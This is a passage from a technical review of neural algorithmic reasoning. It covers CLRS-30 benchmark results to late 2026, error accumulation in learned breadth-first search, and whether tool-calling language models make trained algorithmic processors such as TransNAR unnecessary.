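Errors can also build up in the state that a network carries from step to step. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied this with breadth-first search on SALSA-CLRS, a 2023 benchmark with larger and sparser graphs than CLRS-30. They trained the same network 23 times from different random starting points, then tested it on chains of up to 64 tightly connected clusters. Six of the 23 failed, although they had reproduced every hint in the training data. In one, the search was exact for 15 steps, but by step 17 the network had marked every remaining node as reached, which the researchers call a premature flood.

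Almost all the training graphs were at most five links deep, so the hints gave the network little training on what to do beyond that depth. The network also received each node's number of neighbours, which breadth-first search does not need. In the dense test graphs, this number was at or above the highest value in training, and it pushed the carried state towards marking nodes as reached. When the researchers held this input at a typical value, all six networks became exact. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also prevented the failure. All 23 networks solved sparse mazes about 400 steps deep, so depth alone did not cause the failure.

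This repair would not fix every network. Some of SALSA-CLRS's own models also flooded even though they do not receive the number of neighbours, and the flooding began at nearly the same step on dense and sparse graphs.

### Scores by November 2026

One response is to stop carrying a continuous state between steps. G-ForgetNet, introduced by Bohde and colleagues in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), rebuilds its state at every step from the input and its predicted hints. FloydNet brought a larger gain. Like the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, it updates the vector for each pair of nodes $i,k$ by combining the vectors for $i,j$ and $j,k$ for every middle node $j$. It learns how to combine them and how much weight to give each middle node.

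Mohsenvand's network, published in November 2026, has the same general shape and trains without hints. Its general version counts the middle nodes that pass learned tests and compares the counts, but it also carries real numbers from step to step. A stricter version, which Mohsenvand calls cold, passes on only the results of comparisons and rebuilds its state at each step.

| Network | Hints in training | CLRS-30 average at 64 nodes |
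|---|---|---|
| Message-passing network, 2022 | Yes | 44.99% |
| Ibarz and colleagues, one network per task | Yes | 74.14% |
| G-ForgetNet | Yes | 82.89% |
| FloydNet, without hints | No | 94.81% |
| FloydNet, published score | On 10 tasks | 96.64% |
| Mohsenvand, general version, one network per task | No | 97.04% |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks | No | 97.20% |
| Mohsenvand, version chosen for each task | No | 97.98% |

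The differences at the top are less clear than the ranking suggests. Mohsenvand's general version beats FloydNet's published scores on 10 tasks, ties on 7 and loses on 13. The 97.98% average depends on some choices Mohsenvand made after seeing results. With every choice as first registered, the average is 94.77%. FloydNet also averaged only 90.13% when it trained on the benchmark's fixed set of examples, and needed a continuous supply of new ones to reach 96.64%.

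These two networks also require a lot of computation on large inputs. Both process every middle node for every pair of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes multiplies the computation per step by roughly eight.

### Whole answers and deeper graphs

Because CLRS-30 scores each part of an answer separately, an average of 97% can hide many wrong answers. If errors were independent, only about 14% of answers with 64 parts would be entirely right. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult inputs, so the true share could be much higher. Yu and colleagues trained versions of FloydNet on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Every version scored above 90% on individual links, but the share of tours that were entirely correct ranged from 0% to 96%.

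Some networks do get whole answers right. Twelve CLRS-30 tasks use the input numbers only in comparisons, and on nine of them Mohsenvand's cold version made no errors on any test input in any of three training runs. It also solved depth-first search perfectly on graphs of 128 nodes, eight times the training size. But on the same task, FloydNet's version with hints scored 100% at 64 nodes on CLRS-30 and only 26% in a separate test on random graphs of 160 nodes, where the version without hints scored 61%.

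CLRS-30 also provides little evidence about long computations. The answers in its Bellman-Ford test are only 4 to 7 links deep. Mohsenvand tried trained networks on a map of 250 towns, where the farthest town was 63 roads from the start. For each town, the network had to find the previous town on the shortest route. Three networks of the general version, the design that averages 97.04% on CLRS-30, got 58, 27 and 137 towns right. Three cold networks got all 250 right, but Mohsenvand had built the rule for adding up route lengths into them.

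By late 2026, the best networks get nearly every output right on most CLRS-30 tasks, even on inputs four times larger than those in training, so it is no longer fair to say that they collapse at that size. But Veličković's standard is correctness on all inputs, and a good score at 64 nodes is weak evidence of that. The strongest evidence comes from networks simple enough to check completely, such as those of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. Mohsenvand also proved that 23 small networks for chaining family relations are correct on inputs of every size, provided they receive the right facts and the relations contain no loops. To get such guarantees, researchers have so far had to restrict what the network can store and compute, often using knowledge of the algorithm they want it to learn.

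## Do language models that call tools make the work unnecessary?

A language model that can write and run a program can execute an algorithm exactly on inputs of any size the computer can handle. To sort a million numbers, it writes a line of Python and the interpreter sorts them. A network trained to imitate sorting therefore seems to add little.

The objection comes up mainly as a question from interviewers and colleagues. In the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory*, released on 22 December 2025, the question is "Why not just call a calculator?", and Veličković and his DeepMind colleague Andrew Dudzik answer it.

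### How much running the code helps

Unlike a model that reasons in words, a model that runs code writes its reasoning as a program and has a computer execute it. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested these two differences separately by adding a middle case. Each model first solved a problem in words. It then wrote a Python program for the same problem and worked out in text what the program would return. Finally, Python ran that program.

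The 40 tasks came from CLRS-30, from a collection of NP-hard problems and from the team's own suite. Most of the six models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or old by mid-2026.

| Tasks | Problems | Words | Code, simulated by the model | Code, run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 1,113 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Arithmetic (3 tasks) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
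| Quadratic-time algorithms (16 tasks) | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard problems (6 tasks) | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |

Running the code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points, while having the model simulate the code gained only 0.15 points, which could be chance. Python succeeded where the model's simulation failed in 33% of attempts, and the reverse happened in under 2%, so the benefit came from reliable execution. Veličković could accept this, since he also thinks that ordinary language models execute algorithms badly. The experiment didn't test whether a trained processor inside the model would have helped as much as Python did, because none of the six models had one.

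Running the code still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. In about 70% of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified, the program ran normally and returned a wrong answer. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and programs that ran out of time. All three methods scored zero on ten of the tasks, including some sorting tasks. These models can write a sorting program, so the zeros may be due more to how the tasks were posed than to any limit of Python.

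The team also tried two stronger models on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% when reasoning in words, 41.4% when simulating code and 54.0% when Python ran the code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, so simulation seemed to bring most of its gain. But the three Opus percentages are based on 330, 158 and 138 answers. If every missing answer counted as a failure, Opus would do best in words, with 174 correct answers against 107 from running code. GPT-5.4 would still do better running code, with 175 correct answers against 149 in words. The evidence that tools help is much weaker for the strongest model in the study than for the older ones.

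### TransNAR, the internal tool

Two years earlier, Veličković's group had proposed putting the reliable executor inside the language model instead. To test this, they needed algorithmic problems written as text. *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, from April 2024, had already posed the CLRS-30 tasks to ChatGPT as word problems, usually naming the algorithm to use. In *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues then built a generator that writes out all thirty tasks as text at any size. For example, an insertion-sort problem gives the list 0.561, 0.081, 0.892, 0.565, and the correct answer is 0.081, 0.561, 0.565, 0.892.

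*Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model of 70 million parameters with a processor of the kind that Ibarz and colleagues had trained on all thirty algorithms. The combined model, TransNAR, receives each problem as text for the language model and as a graph for the processor. The processor's weights stay frozen because further training could destroy its ability to handle problems of new sizes.

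The language model reads the processor's vectors through cross-attention, a method that other researchers had used to let language models read images. Each token $i$ of the text has a query vector $q_i$, and each node $u$ of the graph has a key vector $k_u$ and a value vector $v_u$. The token receives

$$\sum_u \alpha_{iu} v_u, \qquad \alpha_{iu} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_w e^{q_i \cdot k_w/\sqrt{d}}},$$

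where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In the sorting example, the token that must produce the first number of the answer could learn to put most of its weight on the node for 0.081. Training adjusts the queries, keys and values so that tokens find the nodes they need. Bounsi and colleagues describe the processor as an "internal tool", one that exchanges vectors with the language model instead of text and so avoids the algorithmic bottleneck.

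TransNAR beat the same language model without a processor on most tasks. On sizes missing from the training data, its lead exceeded 20 percentage points in several of the eight families of algorithms. Part of this lead came from giving answers of the right length, because the plain model often returned too many or too few items on these sizes, which automatically scored zero.

TransNAR did no better than the plain model on four tasks: binary search, quickselect, finding the minimum and finding the maximum subarray. All four involve finding a position in a list. Bounsi and colleagues suspect that the model could not handle positions outside its training data, or that cross-attention did not decode the processor's final vectors well.

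The experiment was only a mild test of larger inputs. The language model trained on problems with up to 12 elements, and the largest test problems had 14, because larger ones would not fit in its context window. The processor had already trained on sizes up to 16. The experiment shows that a language model can draw on a processor for sizes the processor had trained on, but it did not test the pair on sizes that were new to both.

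A more serious limit is that TransNAR needs the problem in graph form. Anyone who has the graph can run the exact algorithm on it and give the language model the answer. Bounsi and colleagues did not compare TransNAR with that approach. They excluded tools from their baselines to measure what language models can do by themselves, and they wrote that most major successes of reasoning with language models came primarily from clever use of a tool. To remove the need for a graph, they suggested distillation, or training an ordinary language model to reproduce what TransNAR has learned, but they did not try it. The resulting model would have no separate processor, so it would have to carry out the algorithm in its own layers, where language models have been unreliable.

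### Wrong inputs, fixed computation and repeated calls

In the 2025 episode, Veličković says that even the best tool in the world will not help a model that "cannot predict the right inputs". This is true, and a similar problem appears in Tong and colleagues' study, where many programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. But a neural processor also depends on its inputs. If an encoder misreads a traffic camera, the processor will find the shortest path for the wrong traffic conditions.

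The reply therefore also needs to claim that vectors lose less information than a tool's inputs, but Ong's parallel solver matched or beat learned processors in that respect. TransNAR doesn't support this claim, because its processor always received a correct graph. With a tool, a person can also read the program and notice a wrong number in it, which is much harder with a vector.

Veličković's second point is about the amount of computation. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token it produces, while many problems need more work as they grow. Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes $n^2$ products of single digits, so two 4-digit numbers need 16 and two 50-digit numbers need 2,500. The answer has up to $2n$ digits. If the model writes one digit per token, the work per token is about

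$$\frac{n^2}{2n} = \frac{n}{2}$$

digit products, or 2 in the first case and 25 in the second. At some length, a fixed amount of work per token will be too little for this method.

A model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps, since every extra token adds computation. Veličković acknowledges that but calls such methods patches that help with one class of problems and fail on another. Giving the model a calculator also works, because the model only has to copy out the two numbers and the calculator does as much computation as they require. So the argument is a good reason to separate execution from the language model, but it does not favour a neural processor over a calculator.

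Dudzik argues that a model would be more efficient if it could do basic arithmetic internally. He imagines a long reasoning problem with many small additions, where a model without this ability would have to stop, call a tool and resume each time.

How much an internal processor saves by avoiding tool calls depends on the problem. If a model has already read the amounts on 30 receipts, one short program can add them all. If it must judge after each receipt whether the next one counts, it may need 30 calls. Dudzik gives no measurements, and an internal processor also takes computation to run. But of the three arguments, only this one would still favour an internal processor if the tool always received the right inputs and never made a mistake.

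### Can language models do arithmetic?

Both men support their case with failures at arithmetic. Dudzik says in the episode that language models cannot really add. His example is a row of eights plus a row of ones ending in a two. With four digits this is

$$8888 + 1112 = 10000, \qquad 8788 + 1112 = 9900.$$

A carry runs through every column in the first sum, but the 7 stops it in the second. Dudzik says that ChatGPT recognises the first pattern, but that on long versions of the second sum it often answers with a one and a row of zeros anyway. Another participant thinks a well-taught model can learn long addition and make only occasional mistakes, as a person would.

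According to the slides for *Monoids & Time*, a talk Veličković gave in Copenhagen in August 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra multiplied two 2-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, two 3-digit numbers 37% of the time and two 4-digit numbers 2% of the time (Veličković, 2024). The prompt simply asked for the product.

These figures describe a model that was old by late 2026, so they cannot support a claim about current models. Tong and colleagues report newer arithmetic scores, but these come from their six mostly small or old models, with no separate arithmetic scores for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of a conjecture in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s. Systems that can do this can carry out long and exact reasoning. How well they multiply 50-digit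 numbers without a tool is a separate question, and it matters less in practice when a calculator is available.

### How the aims changed

The 2021 blueprint was meant to let classical algorithms work on raw data. In April 2023, Veličković gave a talk in Cambridge subtitled "from Toy Experiments to AGI Modules" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In the abstract of *Reasoning Algorithmically* (Veličković, 2023), he repeated the hopes of 2021, added that the work was helping to develop generalist reasoning agents, and acknowledged that his group's interpretation of the method had changed. In 2024, TransNAR made the processor a component of a language model.

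In Copenhagen two months later, Veličković summed up his position as "data & tools are not enough" and said the models' equations probably had to change. He described one problem with graph networks, which update every node in every round, while most algorithms change only a few values at a time. The network must therefore learn to leave most nodes unchanged and make complicated changes to the others.

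His group's response was to design networks whose results do not depend on when messages arrive. Let $U(h, m)$ be the new state of a node after a message $m$ reaches it in state $h$, and let $\oplus$ be the rule for merging messages. The network should satisfy

$$U(U(h, m_1), m_2) = U(h, m_1 \oplus m_2).$$

Suppose a node holds 3 and receives the messages 5 and 7. If the update and the merging rule both take the maximum, the node ends at 7 whether the messages arrive separately or together. If the update instead averages the state with the message, the node moves to 4 and then 5.5 when the messages arrive separately, but ends at 5 when they are first merged by taking the maximum. The condition rules out such updates, so the network does not need examples to learn that timing is irrelevant.

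The mathematics behind this leads to category theory, a general theory of how operations fit together. Earlier work on network design relied on symmetries. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat when shifted sideways. A symmetry can always be undone, but many algorithms discard information. Dijkstra's algorithm gives the same distances for many different graphs, so nobody can recover the graph from its output. Veličković and Dudzik therefore moved to monoids, which allow operations that cannot be undone, and then to categories, which also allow operations that fit together only in some orders, as when one program's output must be a type the next one accepts.

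Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), including Dudzik and Veličković, proposed category theory as a common language for the constraints a network should satisfy and the operations that implement it. In this approach, a layer should preserve the structure of a computation. For example, appending 5 to the list 2, 3 and then summing gives 10, and so does summing the list first and then adding 5. A network that sums lists should satisfy this rule for every list and number, including lists longer than those in training.

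This is a theory for designing networks, and in 2025 it had not yet solved addition. Dudzik explains in the episode that carrying is hard to build into a graph network. When a wheel with ten digits turns from 9 to 0, the next wheel has to move, but the 0 alone does not show this. Even the change from 9 to 0 is ambiguous, since it could come from adding 1, adding 11 or subtracting 9. Digital circuits, such as those in a calculator, handle carrying easily, but he says it is difficult in networks trained by gradient descent, which need continuous quantities.

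A February 2025 biography from CPHC describes Veličković's research as aligning neural networks to classical computation, to assess and improve how they generalise. Running algorithms on raw data is no longer the stated purpose. By the time of the episode, he had also softened his position on tools. He expects neural networks to translate the world into an abstract form and some other component to carry out the computation. He says that component could be built into the network's structure, come from training, or be a tool, and that tools have already proved very useful. He adds that most of the scientific advances he knows of from language models combined the model with a conventional algorithm, and names FunSearch, AlphaCode and AlphaGeometry. He thereby concedes much of the objection, since the choice between a processor and a program becomes a practical one.

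Veličković also no longer asks for correctness on all inputs. In the episode he says he can accept mistakes, since people make them too, but he wants a system to estimate how much effort a problem needs and how likely its answer is to be wrong, and to decline problems that are too large for it. Tools only partly provide this. In Tong and colleagues' study, about 30% of the classified failures came with a clear sign of trouble, such as a crash or a timeout, and the rest looked like ordinary answers. The need is real, but he does not say how a neural processor would meet it.

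### New algorithms from a general model

Veličković and Blundell had also hoped that their programme would yield new algorithms. In November 2026, a general language model produced a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Two of the thirty tasks in the CLRS-30 benchmark, Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms, solve the same problem.

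On 23 November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gave a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Aaronson explains that the best earlier method without randomness had a running time of $n\,\alpha(n)$. The factor $\alpha(n)$, the inverse of the Ackermann function, grows so slowly that it makes almost no difference in practice. A linear-time method that used random choices already existed, but removing the randomness had been a major open problem for decades.

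Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked, simplified and clarified the work.

This achieves what Veličković and Blundell had hoped for, although they expected new algorithms to come from a network that had learned several old ones. The new algorithm came instead from a general-purpose language model, whose ideas people could read and verify. Specialised processors could still find new algorithms too, but this result removes much of the reason to build them for that purpose. Since the new method is an ordinary algorithm, a computer can run it exactly, without a network to imitate it.
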